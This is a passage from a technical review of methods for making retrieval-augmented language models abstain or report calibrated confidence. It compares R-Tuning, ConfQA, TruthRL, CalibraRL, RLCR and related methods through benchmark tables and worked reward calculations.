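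Most of CtrlA's gain on PopQA did not depend on honesty steering. The Mistral model scored 58.5% without steering, and telling it to be honest instead of steering it gave 60.2%. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, a moderate steering strength (λ) improved answers, but a large one quickly made them worse.

Liu and colleagues tested the confidence direction on 100 questions. It indicated confidence for 47 of 50 answerable questions and a lack of it for 42 of 50 unanswerable ones. This is a good result for deciding when to search, but it doesn't show that the score distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, or supported answers from unsupported ones. The direction comes from a model imitating confidence, so it may partly represent tone. CtrlA also doesn't check whether the retrieved passages are relevant, a limitation Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

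### Measuring an answer together with its grade

Filice, Haramaty and colleagues (2025), in *Generate but Verify*, propose evaluating the answer and its grade as a pair. A system receives a question and passages, and returns an answer and a label of 1 if it predicts that the passages support the answer, or 0 if not. They define two measures:

precision = supported answers labelled 1 ÷ all answers labelled 1

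recall = supported answers labelled 1 ÷ questions for which the passages support some answer

Precision here is the share of answers labeled as supported that are in fact supported, not the share of given answers that are correct. Suppose the passages support an answer to 80 of 100 questions. The system writes supported answers to 56 of them and labels 60 answers as supported, 48 of them correctly. Its precision is 48 ÷ 60, or 80%, and its recall is 48 ÷ 80, or 60%. Of the 32 answerable questions it misses, it wrote no supported answer to 24 and rejected its own supported answer to 8. A test of the grader alone would not count the 24.

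Filice and colleagues tested six open models on about 11,000 questions from Natural Questions, NoMIRACL (user questions with passages that people had marked as relevant or irrelevant) and BioASQ (biomedical questions). They counted an answer as supported if it agreed with the reference answer and the passages supported that reference answer. This rule wrongly classifies an answer as unsupported if the answer repeats an error from a passage, but such cases should be rare in these datasets.

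The table shows F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) averaged over the three datasets. The reasoning prompt includes two worked examples and an instruction to explain the documents' contents before answering.

| | Accept every answer: plain / reasoning prompt | Check each answer: plain / reasoning prompt | Plain prompt that allows "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 37.0 / 56.7 | 41.6 / 59.0 | 29.3 |
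| Llama 3 8B | 58.5 / 61.9 | 61.4 / 64.5 | 55.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.8 / 66.4 | 69.8 / 70.8 | 69.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 67.7 / 67.7 | 71.4 / 72.5 | 71.8 |

The two large models checked their own answers, while a small entailment model checked the other two models' answers. For the smallest model, a better prompt for writing the answer helped far more than checking the answer afterwards. For the large models, the check improved results by about 4 to 5 points, and the reasoning prompt improved them by at most about 1 point.

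But the large models did just as well with the plain prompt if it allowed them to answer "don't know". The check also had a small advantage in the comparison, because Filice and colleagues reported its best result over all possible thresholds. Its main practical benefit is a score that lets an operator choose between higher precision and higher recall.

Grading a finished answer generally worked better than asking beforehand whether the passages contained an answer. With the reasoning prompt, grading afterwards raised F1 from 68.3 to 72.5 for Qwen, but only from 70.2 to 70.8 for the largest Llama model.

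The grade can also trigger another attempt. On BioASQ, where half the questions had only irrelevant passages, Filice and colleagues replaced rejected answers with answers from the model's memory. Accuracy rose by 10.4 points for the largest Llama model and 8.1 for Qwen, but hardly at all for the two Falcon models. On the other two datasets, where more than 80% of questions had a relevant passage, most models gained little or nothing. The replacement answers may be correct, but the passages don't support them.

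### Whether a model can catch its own misreading

Suppose a model mistakes "All Things Must Pass" for Harrison's first solo album and answers 27. If it makes the same mistake when grading, it will calculate 27 again and approve the answer. A second model may know the right album or rely more closely on the passage.

Some errors don't involve a misreading, however. The program may have picked a wrong token by chance, or the model may have lost a fact between reading the passage and writing the answer. Sun and colleagues found that when Llama models made unsupported claims, their attention was usually on the right text. Grading is also easier than answering in some ways, because the model has a specific statement to compare with the passage.

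A checker misses more errors when it shares the misreadings that caused them. In an invented example, a model gives 80 supported and 20 unsupported answers, and a checker accepts all the supported ones. If the checker catches 80% of the errors, 4 remain among the 84 accepted answers, and precision is 95%. If half of the errors come from misreadings that the checker shares, and it catches only 20% of those but still 80% of the rest, 10 errors remain and precision falls to 89%. Testing the checker on other models' answers would not reveal this weakness.

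The large models in *Generate but Verify* caught some of their own errors, since their checks did better than accepting every answer. But many of the test questions came without adequate passages. A model can probably notice that a passage about something else doesn't contain its answer more easily than it can notice that it misread the right passage. The published scores combine both kinds of error, so they don't show how often self-grading catches a misreading.

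A further experiment by Filice and colleagues gives indirect evidence. They extended the method of Joren and colleagues, which combines the model's own estimate of whether its answer is correct with a judgement of whether the passages are sufficient. Filice and colleagues replaced the judgement of the passages with a check of the finished answer. The table shows the area under the accuracy-coverage curve on Natural Questions, where a larger area is better.

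| | Own estimate only | With judgement of the passages | With check of the finished answer | Who checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 3B | 69.7 | 69.4 | 74.3 | Separate entailment model |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.3 | 70.1 | 74.3 | Separate entailment model |
| Llama 3 70B | 74.8 | 78.9 | 79.6 | The same model |

The new check added 4 to 5 points when a separate model did the checking and less than 1 point when the answering model checked itself. The pattern was the same on BioASQ, where separate checking added 4.5 and 5.7 points and self-checking added 1.6. We would expect this if models share mistakes with their own checks, but the self-checking model is also much larger, its judgement of the passages was already useful, and it had less room to improve. In preliminary tests, the large models were better checkers than the entailment model, so independence does not always make up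 for weaker checking. A fair test would have one large model grade both its own misreadings and those of another model of similar ability.

Token probabilities were a much weaker check than grading. Filice and colleagues also tried the method from *ClashEval*, which compares the token probabilities of the model's answers with and without the passages. Its F1 score was almost the same as that from accepting every answer, and for the largest Llama model both scores were 65.8.

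Mistakes that a model makes in both answering and grading could do more harm when its grades feed back into its training. *Generate Discriminate Evolve* describes a system that trains one model to write answers and score how faithful each sentence is, and then improves it over repeated rounds. If the model scores its own misreading as faithful in one round, the next round can make that misreading more likely. Checking a sample of the sentences scored as faithful with a different model would show whether this is happening.

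## Training models to answer only when confident

Developers can train a model to write "I don't know" when its answer would probably be wrong, instead of having a system grade every finished answer. Most of these methods label or reward answers by comparing them with reference answers, so the model does not learn from its own mistaken grades. But a correct answer from memory gets the same label or reward as one that the passages support.

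### Learning from examples of abstention

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, had a model answer every question in a training set and compared its answers with the reference answers. They then trained the model to write the reference answer to every question, followed by "I am sure" if its original answer had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong.

They also tried sorting the questions without using the reference answers. In this version the model answers each question ten times, and the program measures how much the answers vary:

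u = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of the ten attempts that gave a particular answer. Ten identical answers give a u of 0, and an even split between two answers gives 0.69. The half of the questions with the highest u get the label "I am unsure".

The results were mostly good. On MMLU subjects absent from training, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 77.4 on average precision, compared with 67.4 after ordinary training on the same questions. Average precision is high when correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. But on unfamiliar subjects in ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, a 7-billion-parameter model scored lower than with ordinary training (74.6 against 78.1).

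R-Tuning still trains the model to write answers that it did not know. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfRAG*, suspect that this confuses the model, and their method, ConfQA, removes those answers. It has four steps:

1. A program creates 3,000 questions about single facts from DBpedia, a public database, such as which country a company is located in. A third concern very popular subjects, a third moderately popular ones and a third obscure ones.
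2. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model answers them, with an instruction to answer only if it is confident.
3. A larger Llama model compares each answer with the reference answer.
4. If the answer was right, the reference answer becomes the training target. If not, the target is "I am unsure about the answer".

If a model answers without any passages and correctly gives George Harrison's age as 25, it would learn to keep that answer. If it answers 27, it would learn to express uncertainty instead, and its training would not include the correct age. Training takes only about 100 steps, and more steps can make the model overfit.

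The table shows the effect on four sets of questions when no passages are supplied. IMDb is a film database, and CRAG is a benchmark with questions on finance, sports, music, films and general knowledge.

| | Correct, before → after (%) | Wrong, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 52.0 → 31.5 | 26.0 → 5.2 |
| IMDb | 44.8 → 32.5 | 21.0 → 4.2 |
| SimpleQA | 20.0 → 4.9 | 35.9 → 2.1 |
| CRAG | 58.7 → 39.4 | 25.7 → 4.4 |

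Huang and colleagues summarize this as a fall in hallucination rates from 20–40% to below 5%, though the rate on DBpedia was 5.2%. The model also lost many correct answers. On DBpedia, correct answers fell by 20.5 points and wrong ones by 20.8, so the model gained almost nothing if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure details, it avoided more than two wrong answers for each correct one it lost.

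### The prompt as a switch

ConfQA depends on the instruction to answer only if confident, both during training and when the model is used. On SimpleQA, neither the instruction nor the training helped much without the other.

| SimpleQA: correct / wrong (%) | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.0 / 35.9 | 16.8 / 35.2 |
| After training | 17.3 / 26.8 | 4.9 / 2.1 |

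The instruction therefore works much like a control token. Training links it to cautious answering, and if the operator leaves it out, most of the correct answers come back, along with most of the wrong ones.

The training data also affects how often the model answers. When Huang and colleagues trained the model on the reference answers to all 3,000 questions, with no abstentions, its wrong answers on SimpleQA rose to 68.4% even with the instruction. Teaching a model facts it doesn't know apparently also teaches it to guess. Replacing the DBpedia questions with MMLU exam questions reduced wrong answers on CRAG to 0.3%, but it also reduced correct answers to 7.0%. Huang and colleagues think the mixture of tasks in MMLU lowered the model's confidence in general.

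With the same DBpedia questions, R-Tuning gave fewer correct answers than ConfQA and more wrong ones on all four benchmarks. However, Huang and colleagues used their own version of R-Tuning in the comparison, and they had developed ConfQA for this kind of question.

None of this training included retrieved passages. In a retrieval system, a model can draw on the passages as well as its memory to answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) therefore includes passages in the training prompts and trains the model to refuse only when its memory and the passages together don't provide the answer.

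### Searching only when the model is unsure

ConfRAG uses ConfQA's abstentions to decide when to retrieve. For a question whose answer doesn't change over time, the system starts the model and the search at the same time. If the model answers, the system stops the search and returns the answer. If the model abstains, the system waits for the search results, and an ordinary Llama model writes an answer from them. For questions about changing facts, the system always uses the search.

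Stated confidence would have been a poor basis for deciding when to answer. On CRAG, when the original Llama model's stated confidence was 80%, only 33% of its answers were correct.

| | SimpleQA: correct / wrong (%) | SimpleQA: median time | CRAG: correct / wrong (%) | CRAG: median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 20.0 / 35.9 | 0.48 s | 58.7 / 25.7 | 0.48 s |
| Always search | 78.1 / 10.5 | 1.90 s | 61.1 / 23.8 | 1.90 s |
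| ConfRAG | 77.2 / 11.5 | 1.80 s | 62.3 / 23.5 | 1.28 s |

ConfRAG was about as accurate as searching for every question. It cut waiting time by a third on CRAG, where ConfQA answered 44% of the questions without searching, but by very little on SimpleQA, where ConfQA answered only 7% without searching.

Huang and colleagues calculate that the system could exceed 95% accuracy on CRAG if retrieval always led to the right answer. In the real system, most errors came after retrieval. ConfQA itself answered 4.4% of all CRAG questions wrongly, so the other 19.1 points of the system's error rate must have come from the 56.2% of questions that it passed on to retrieval. About a third of those questions therefore ended in a wrong answer. Training the model to recognize gaps in its memory does not teach it to judge whether the retrieved passages are adequate.

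### Rewards for three outcomes

The labels in ConfQA and R-Tuning record what the model could answer before training, although training then changes the model. Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring new answers throughout training. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, use a common version called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, a judge gives each answer a reward, and the program calculates

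advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose a model answers the Harrison question twice, once with "27", which is wrong, and once with "I don't know". If the reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, both responses get −1, so their advantages are zero and training favors neither. TruthRL gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The abstention then has an advantage of +1, and the wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

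The same reward of zero can also discourage abstention. If the model answers correctly three times and abstains once, the average reward is 0.75, so the abstention scores below average. An abstention scores above average whenever the group contains more wrong answers than correct ones, which is the same break-even point as for effective reliability with a penalty of 1.

Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG and tested them on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The table gives averages across the four datasets for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with retrieved passages. The last column is effective reliability, which Wei and colleagues call truthfulness.

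| | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Correct − wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.7 | 54.1 | −16.4 |
| R-Tuning | 40.1 | 48.8 | −8.7 |
| Reward for correctness only | 52.2 | 47.7 | 4.5 |
| TruthRL | 44.4 | 18.8 | 25.6 |

Rewarding only correctness produced the most correct answers, but the model almost stopped abstaining. Training with TruthRL instead produced fewer correct answers but reduced wrong answers by well over half.

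An operator can make the model more or less cautious by changing the reward for abstaining. On CRAG, raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 lowered wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8% and correct ones from 56.6% to 50.5%. Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of 0 because it gave the largest surplus of correct answers over wrong ones. But on these figures, 0.5 would be better for an operator who thinks a wrong answer does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

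They also tried marking in advance the questions the model couldn't answer. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and marked the question as unknown if all were wrong. The model then earned +1 for abstaining on an unknown question. This did not improve on the simple reward, probably because the marks became outdated as the model learned.

The method needs a good judge, normally a large Llama model that compares each answer with the reference answer. When Wei and colleagues used fixed rules instead, the trained model got 3.6% of the CRAG questions wrong and none right, so it must have abstained on the rest. Such rules can reject correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. If they do so often enough, abstaining becomes the model's best strategy for nearly every question.

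### Adding confidence to the reward

TruthRL gives every wrong answer the same reward, whether the model was nearly certain or choosing between several unlikely answers. It also gives every abstention a reward of zero before comparing the responses in a group. CalibraRL (Zhang and colleagues, a different team from R-Tuning's) changes both rewards.

For an answer, the reward is

2y − 1 − 0.5(c − y)²

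where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the mean probability of the answer's tokens. The first part, 2y − 1, gives the same +1 or −1 as TruthRL. The rest is a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared difference between confidence and outcome.

| | Confidence 0.9 | Confidence 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.995 | 0.68 |
| Wrong answer | −1.405 | −1.02 |

Training penalizes a wrong answer more when the model's confidence is high, but a wrong answer never receives a positive reward, even when confidence is low. The program treats the confidence c as a fixed number when it updates the model. The penalty therefore changes how much each sampled answer affects training, but doesn't directly adjust the token probabilities to match the outcomes.

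The reward for abstaining depends on how well the model did when it answered the same question. In Natural Questions, Zhang and colleagues found questions that a model abstained on once but otherwise answered correctly nearly every time. They also found many that it otherwise nearly always got wrong.

Suppose a group contains two correct answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. The program estimates p, the chance that the model is right when it answers this question. It starts with a Beta(1,1) distribution, in which all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Adding the number of correct answers to the first parameter and the number of wrong ones to the second gives Beta(3,5), which has a mean of 0.375.

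The program then calculates q, the probability that p is below one half. For Beta(3,5), q equals the chance of getting at least three heads in seven tosses of a fair coin, which is 99/128, or 0.773. The reward for each abstention is

0.5 × (2q − 1) = 0.5 × (2 × 0.773 − 1) = 0.273

With four correct answers and two wrong ones, the reward would be −0.273. The reward is further from zero when there are more answers in the same ratio. For example, it would be 0.46 with ten correct answers and twenty wrong ones, which is higher than with two correct and four wrong. If every response in the group is an abstention, q is one half, all the rewards are zero, and the group has no effect on the model.

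TruthRL also favours abstaining in the first group, because wrong answers outnumber correct ones there. The advantage of abstaining is 0.30 with TruthRL's rewards and 0.53 with CalibraRL's, excluding the confidence penalty. CalibraRL thus strengthens a preference for abstaining that the comparison within the group already creates.

### What CalibraRL improved

Zhang and colleagues trained two models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 10,000 questions from each of three datasets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. They sampled 32 responses to each training question. Every method used the same five passages for each question. The next table gives averages over the three datasets.

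| | LLaMA3-8B: precision (%) | LLaMA3-8B: effective reliability (%) | Qwen2.5-7B: precision (%) | Qwen2.5-7B: effective reliability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 50.0 | 2.2 | 51.7 | 4.1 |
| TruthRL | 64.6 | 21.9 | 60.3 | 15.4 |
| CalibraRL without the confidence penalty | 67.3 | 21.5 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| CalibraRL with a fixed reward of 0 for abstaining | 67.1 | 21.6 | 64.5 | 20.3 |
| CalibraRL | 68.7 | 21.8 | 65.2 | 20.9 |

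On LLaMA3-8B, precision was four points higher than with TruthRL, but correct answers minus wrong ones stayed level, so the model must have answered fewer questions. The result for Qwen is stronger because both measures improved by about five points.

CalibraRL makes two changes to the reward used in TruthRL. Removing either one lowered precision by only 0.7 to 1.6 points, so each change achieved most of the improvement without the other. Zhang and colleagues ran every experiment with a single random seed, so differences of about one point could be due to chance. Training with R-Tuning's examples before CalibraRL made the results worse, lowering LLaMA3-8B's average precision to 60.1%.

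Expected calibration error fell by an average of 30.8% across both models and all three datasets, but it remained high in some cases. On HotpotQA, for example, LLaMA3-8B's error fell from 0.433 to 0.348, so its token probabilities still differed from its accuracy by about 35 percentage points on average.

The comparison is with the original models, so it doesn't show whether the confidence penalty caused the improvement or whether TruthRL's simpler reward would have done as well. Calibration error is also measured only on the questions a model answers, and accuracy on those rises when the model abstains on hard questions. On Natural Questions, LLaMA3-8B's precision rose by 26 points, while its calibration error fell by only 12.5 points. If its confidence scores were mostly too high both before and after training, its average confidence must have risen from about 0.75 to 0.88, and calibration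 improved because accuracy rose faster than confidence.

Transfer between datasets was uneven. LLaMA3-8B had positive effective reliability on all three datasets after training on Natural Questions or HotpotQA. After training on TriviaQA, it scored 9.7% on Natural Questions and −1.4% on HotpotQA, compared with 14.4% and 5.1% for the models trained on those datasets. TriviaQA's questions are easier for these models and rarely require combining documents, so a model trained on them may learn to answer too readily.

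### Training the confidence that a model states

CalibraRL reads confidence from token probabilities. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to state it. With their method, RLCR, the model reasons about a question, answers it, analyses its own uncertainty and writes a number q between 0 and 1. The reward is

y − (q − y)²

where y is again 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when q equals p. Substituting p for q gives an expected reward of p − p(1 − p), or p². This grows with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true chance of being right.

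Some measures of calibration lack this property. If a logarithmic score replaced the squared difference, an answer with an even chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0, so the model could score higher by answering wrongly on purpose.

Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train a Qwen2.5-7B model on HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the examples included both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third included only one, and a third included neither, so the model had to learn how missing evidence affects its chance of being right. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained only to be correct, and its accuracy was almost the same (62.1% compared with 63.0%). On six other datasets, the calibration error was 0.21 for the RLCR model and 0.46 for the other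 model.

An RLCR model always answers, so an operator who wants it to abstain must set a threshold on its stated confidence. On unfamiliar questions, the calibration error of 0.21 means that a threshold of 80% could let through answers that are right much less than 80% of the time.

### Checking training answers against retrieved text

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, check training responses against retrieved web pages on the subject instead of a reference answer. A second model compares each response with the pages, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Even a long response therefore gets no reward if one claim is contradicted. The pages are used only for this check, so the trained model answers without passages.

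An abstention contains nothing that the documents could contradict, so it earns the same reward as a correct answer. To stop the model from abstaining all the time, the program also penalizes changes from the original model's behaviour:

objective = reward − β × distance from the original model

The distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. When β was too small, the model wrote very short, uninformative responses. With a suitable β, a Qwen3-8B model's wrong answers on PopQA fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and it abstained on 55.2% of questions. Its accuracy when forced to answer every question hardly changed (20.2% before and 20.6% after), so it had not lost factual knowledge.

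This method uses retrieved text but doesn't require the text to support the answer. An answer claiming that "Wonderwall Music" was a film soundtrack could still earn the full reward if the documents contained nothing about whether it was. The training discourages claims that contradict the documents, and such claims are similar to intrinsic hallucinations. It doesn't discourage claims that the documents neither support nor contradict.

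### Changing only the prompt

An operator without access to a model's weights can try to get similar behaviour with a prompt. *I-CALM* asks the model for an answer and a confidence score, and tells it that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 0.4. The prompt also lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The points appear only in the prompt and aren't used to train the model.

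With these payoffs, answering is worthwhile when p − (1 − p) is more than 0.4, which means p is above 70%. A well-calibrated model that followed the rule would therefore get fewer than 30% of its answers wrong. On PopQA, without passages, GPT-5 mini answered 56.4% of the questions and got 35.5% of those answers wrong. This was much better than the 53.3% with a plain prompt, but still above 30%, so the model either was overconfident or didn't follow the rule consistently.

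Simply allowing models to respond "I don't know" had less predictable effects. GPT-5 mini then answered 29% of the questions, while a small Llama 3 model answered only 0.2%. A third approach, keeping only the answers with the highest stated confidence, gave GPT-5 mini a slightly lower error rate (32.3%) than *I-CALM* at the same coverage. But averaged over three models, *I-CALM* was better at abstaining on the right questions.

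Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Risk of Retrieval-augmented Generation*, had earlier developed a method that uses only prompts for answers based on passages. After the model answers, the system tells it in one prompt that the passages may be poor and in another that it may have used them badly, and asks for a new answer each time. If both new answers match the original, the system keeps it, and if both differ, the system discards it. If only one differs, the model decides. In tests with ChatGPT and a Mistral model, the method discarded more of the wrong answers than earlier prompts did in three of four settings, but it reduced the share of wrong answers among those kept by only about 3% on average. It also keeps any misreading that the model repeats in response to both prompts.

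## Whether errors fall because answers are better grounded or because systems say less

An error rate can fall because a system uses its passages better, abstains more often or makes fewer claims. Suppose a system says that George Harrison was 27 when his first solo album came out and adds that the album was a film soundtrack, which the passage doesn't mention. Better use of the passage would correct the age to 25. Abstention would replace the answer with "I don't know", and a shorter answer might leave out the soundtrack. Each change improves some published metric, but only the first gives the user the correct age.

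### What replaced the wrong answers

For CalibraRL, which trains a model to abstain with rewards that depend on confidence, Zhang and colleagues report summary metrics instead of the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Two of the metrics are enough to recover them:

wrong = 100 − truthfulness

correct = effective reliability + wrong

On Natural Questions, the LLaMA3-8B model trained with CalibraRL had a truthfulness of 87.9% and an effective reliability of 14.4%. It therefore answered 26.5% of questions correctly and 12.1% wrongly, and abstained on the other 61.4%. The table applies the same calculation to other methods, all of which received the same passages.

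| | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 27.5 | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.9 |
| Reward for correctness only | 49.5 | 50.5 | 0.1 | 49.5 |
| TruthRL | 33.7 | 19.4 | 46.9 | 63.5 |
| CalibraRL | 26.5 | 12.1 | 61.4 | 68.7 |

CalibraRL gave two-thirds fewer wrong answers than prompting and raised precision by 26 points, but it also gave slightly fewer correct answers. The net effect was to replace wrong answers with abstentions. This helps anyone a wrong answer could harm, but it isn't evidence that the model uses its passages better.

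Per 100 questions, CalibraRL also abstained on 14.5 more than TruthRL did, and gave 7.2 fewer correct answers and 7.3 fewer wrong ones. Withholding 14.5 of TruthRL's answers at random would have removed about 9.2 correct answers and 5.3 wrong ones. CalibraRL therefore did slightly better than random abstention.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA are more favourable to CalibraRL. TruthRL and CalibraRL happened to answer almost the same share of questions (78.9% and 78.6%). CalibraRL gave more correct answers (63.2% against 59.7%) and fewer wrong ones (15.4% against 19.3%), which extra abstention can't explain.

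Wei and colleagues tested TruthRL with and without retrieved passages, and their comparison provides some evidence that training can improve the use of passages. The table gives averages over four datasets for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

| | Without passages: correct / wrong (%) | With passages: correct / wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.1 / 53.1 | 37.7 / 54.1 |
| Reward for correctness only | 36.7 / 63.3 | 52.2 / 47.7 |
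| TruthRL | 31.0 / 20.5 | 44.4 / 18.8 |

Without passages, rewarding only correctness made the model guess more, and wrong answers rose by 10 points. With passages, wrong answers fell by 6 points even though the model almost stopped abstaining, so some wrong answers must have become correct. TruthRL also increased correct answers only when the model had passages.

The results for a Qwen model were less clear. With passages, rewarding only correctness raised its correct answers from 38.6% to 47.9%, but its wrong answers also rose, from 46.5% to 50.1%.

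### Comparing systems at equal coverage

The same system can have very different error rates depending on how often it answers. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) shows this for a retrieval system on Biased-NQ, an adversarial version of Natural Questions. A critic model estimates how safe it is to answer each question, and the system abstains when the estimate is below a threshold.

| Coverage | Precision | Correct, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions |
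|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52.6% | 52.6 | 47.4 |
| 80% | 62.0% | 49.6 | 30.4 |
| 50% | 78.0% | 39.0 | 11.0 |

The rows differ only in the threshold. At 50% coverage, this system could appear 25 points more precise than one that answers every question, even if none of its answers were better. To compare the two fairly, an evaluator would adjust the threshold until both answer the same share of questions.

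*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained search agents with different shares of unanswerable questions. Raising the share from 20% to 30% increased refusals from 29.3% to 52.2% and reduced accuracy from 42.5% to 30.5%, while precision rose by only one point, so the extra refusals were hardly better than random. A share of 10% worked better. Compared with training on no unanswerable questions, it raised accuracy from 47.2% to 48.3% and precision from 47.4% to 51.0%.

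Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, derive a formula that separates better answers from better abstention. (This is a different team from CalibraRL's.) If the original model has an error rate of r₀ when it answers everything, a method with coverage c has the error rate

r = r₀/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c

A is the number of wrong answers the method corrects minus the number of correct answers it makes wrong, all divided by the number of questions it answers. D is the share of the questions the method declines to answer for which the original model's answer was wrong.

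Suppose the original model gets 60 of 100 questions wrong, and a new method answers only 50 of them. The method corrects six wrong answers and makes two correct answers wrong, so A is 4/50, or 0.08. The original model was wrong on 42 of the 50 questions the method leaves unanswered, so D is 42/50, or 0.84. The error rate among answered questions is therefore 60/50 − 0.08 − 0.84 = 0.28. A system that chose its abstentions equally well but kept the original answers would have an error rate of 0.36.

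Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied the formula to TruthRL with three models and three datasets, without retrieved passages. On average, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions replaced answers that would have been wrong. The figure was 59.5% when they instead used a threshold on the original model's token probabilities, and 84.6% with a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across several sampled answers. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers.

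This suggested a simpler method, which they call TAPS. They train a model only to answer correctly, then withhold answers with low confidence scores. These scores come from a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal vectors whether an answer is correct. The table shows the average error rate among answered questions. In each row, all systems have the same coverage as the method named on the left.

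| Method that trains abstention | Its own error rate (%) | Original model with threshold (%) | TAPS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
| UCPO, another reinforcement-learning method | 32.0 | 26.1 | 22.6 |
| TruthRL | 26.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than putting a threshold on the original model's answers. TAPS had a slightly lower average error rate than TruthRL, but only because of the one reasoning model in the test. TruthRL had slightly lower error rates on the other two models.

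TAPS also lets an operator change coverage without retraining. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, its coverage varied by less than five points in eight of nine settings. They have not yet tested whether TAPS works as well with retrieved passages.

### Replaying the same searches with different confidence scores

Calibration can also raise precision by changing when a system answers. Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, isolates this effect by recording a model's answers and then applying different decision rules to the same recordings:

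1. Each question comes with a fixed set of passages in three batches. The batches mix supporting passages with distracting ones.
2. The model answers and states its confidence before seeing any passages and again after each batch.
3. A program fits a calibration curve on separate questions. The curve converts stated confidence into the share of answers that were correct at that level.
4. The program replays the recordings twice, once with the stated confidence and once with the calibrated score. In both replays the system gives an answer as soon as the score reaches 0.7. Otherwise it reads the next batch, and if the score is still too low after all three, it gives no answer.

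The two replays differ only in the score. The table also includes a system that always reads all three batches and then answers.

| | HotpotQA: correct / precision / coverage (%) | MuSiQue: correct / precision / coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4, stated confidence | 42.1 / 42.1 / 100.0 | 15.9 / 15.9 / 99.7 |
| Mistral Small 4, calibrated score | 46.3 / 83.1 / 55.7 | 3.3 / 45.5 / 7.3 |
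| Mistral Small 4, always three batches | 83.0 / 83.0 / 100.0 | 54.9 / 54.9 / 100.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, stated confidence | 70.7 / 70.9 / 99.6 | 45.6 / 49.9 / 91.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, calibrated score | 78.7 / 89.0 / 88.5 | 28.9 / 80.3 / 36.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, always three batches | 89.3 / 89.3 / 100.0 | 61.7 / 61.7 / 100.0 |

Calibration raised precision for all three models on both datasets, by 16 to 41 points. The share of all questions answered correctly rose by 4 to 15 points on HotpotQA but fell by 3 to 17 points on MuSiQue. It rose on HotpotQA because calibration lowered many confidence scores below 0.7, so the system read more passages and often found a better answer. On the harder MuSiQue questions, the score often stayed below 0.7 even after three batches of passages, and the system abstained.

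The largest gain in precision was on HotpotQA, where calibration raised Mistral's precision from 42.1% to 83.1%. But the third system, which always reads three batches, reached almost the same precision (83.0%) while answering every question. It used 3 retrievals per question instead of an average of 2.44.

Calibration is more useful when wrong answers do more harm. Per 100 MuSiQue questions, GPT-OSS gave about 7 wrong answers with the calibrated score and 38 when it always read everything. It also gave 33 fewer correct answers with the calibrated score, so the score is better if a wrong answer does slightly more harm than a correct one does good.

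Chhikara points out that the two replays use the same threshold but not the same coverage, so the higher precision doesn't mean that calibrated scores separate correct answers from wrong ones any better. The calibration curve keeps the scores in the same order, apart from ties.

The calibration curve also became unreliable as the model read more passages. Before Mistral had read any, the curve cut its calibration error from 44.2 to 2.5 points. After three batches of passages, the calibrated scores had a larger error than the scores the model stated (23.0 against 15.4 points). An operator should therefore calibrate confidence on answers written with as much evidence as the system will have in use.

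### Why calibrated scores can still force a trade-off

To withhold only the wrong answers, a system needs scores that separate them from the correct ones, which good calibration doesn't guarantee.

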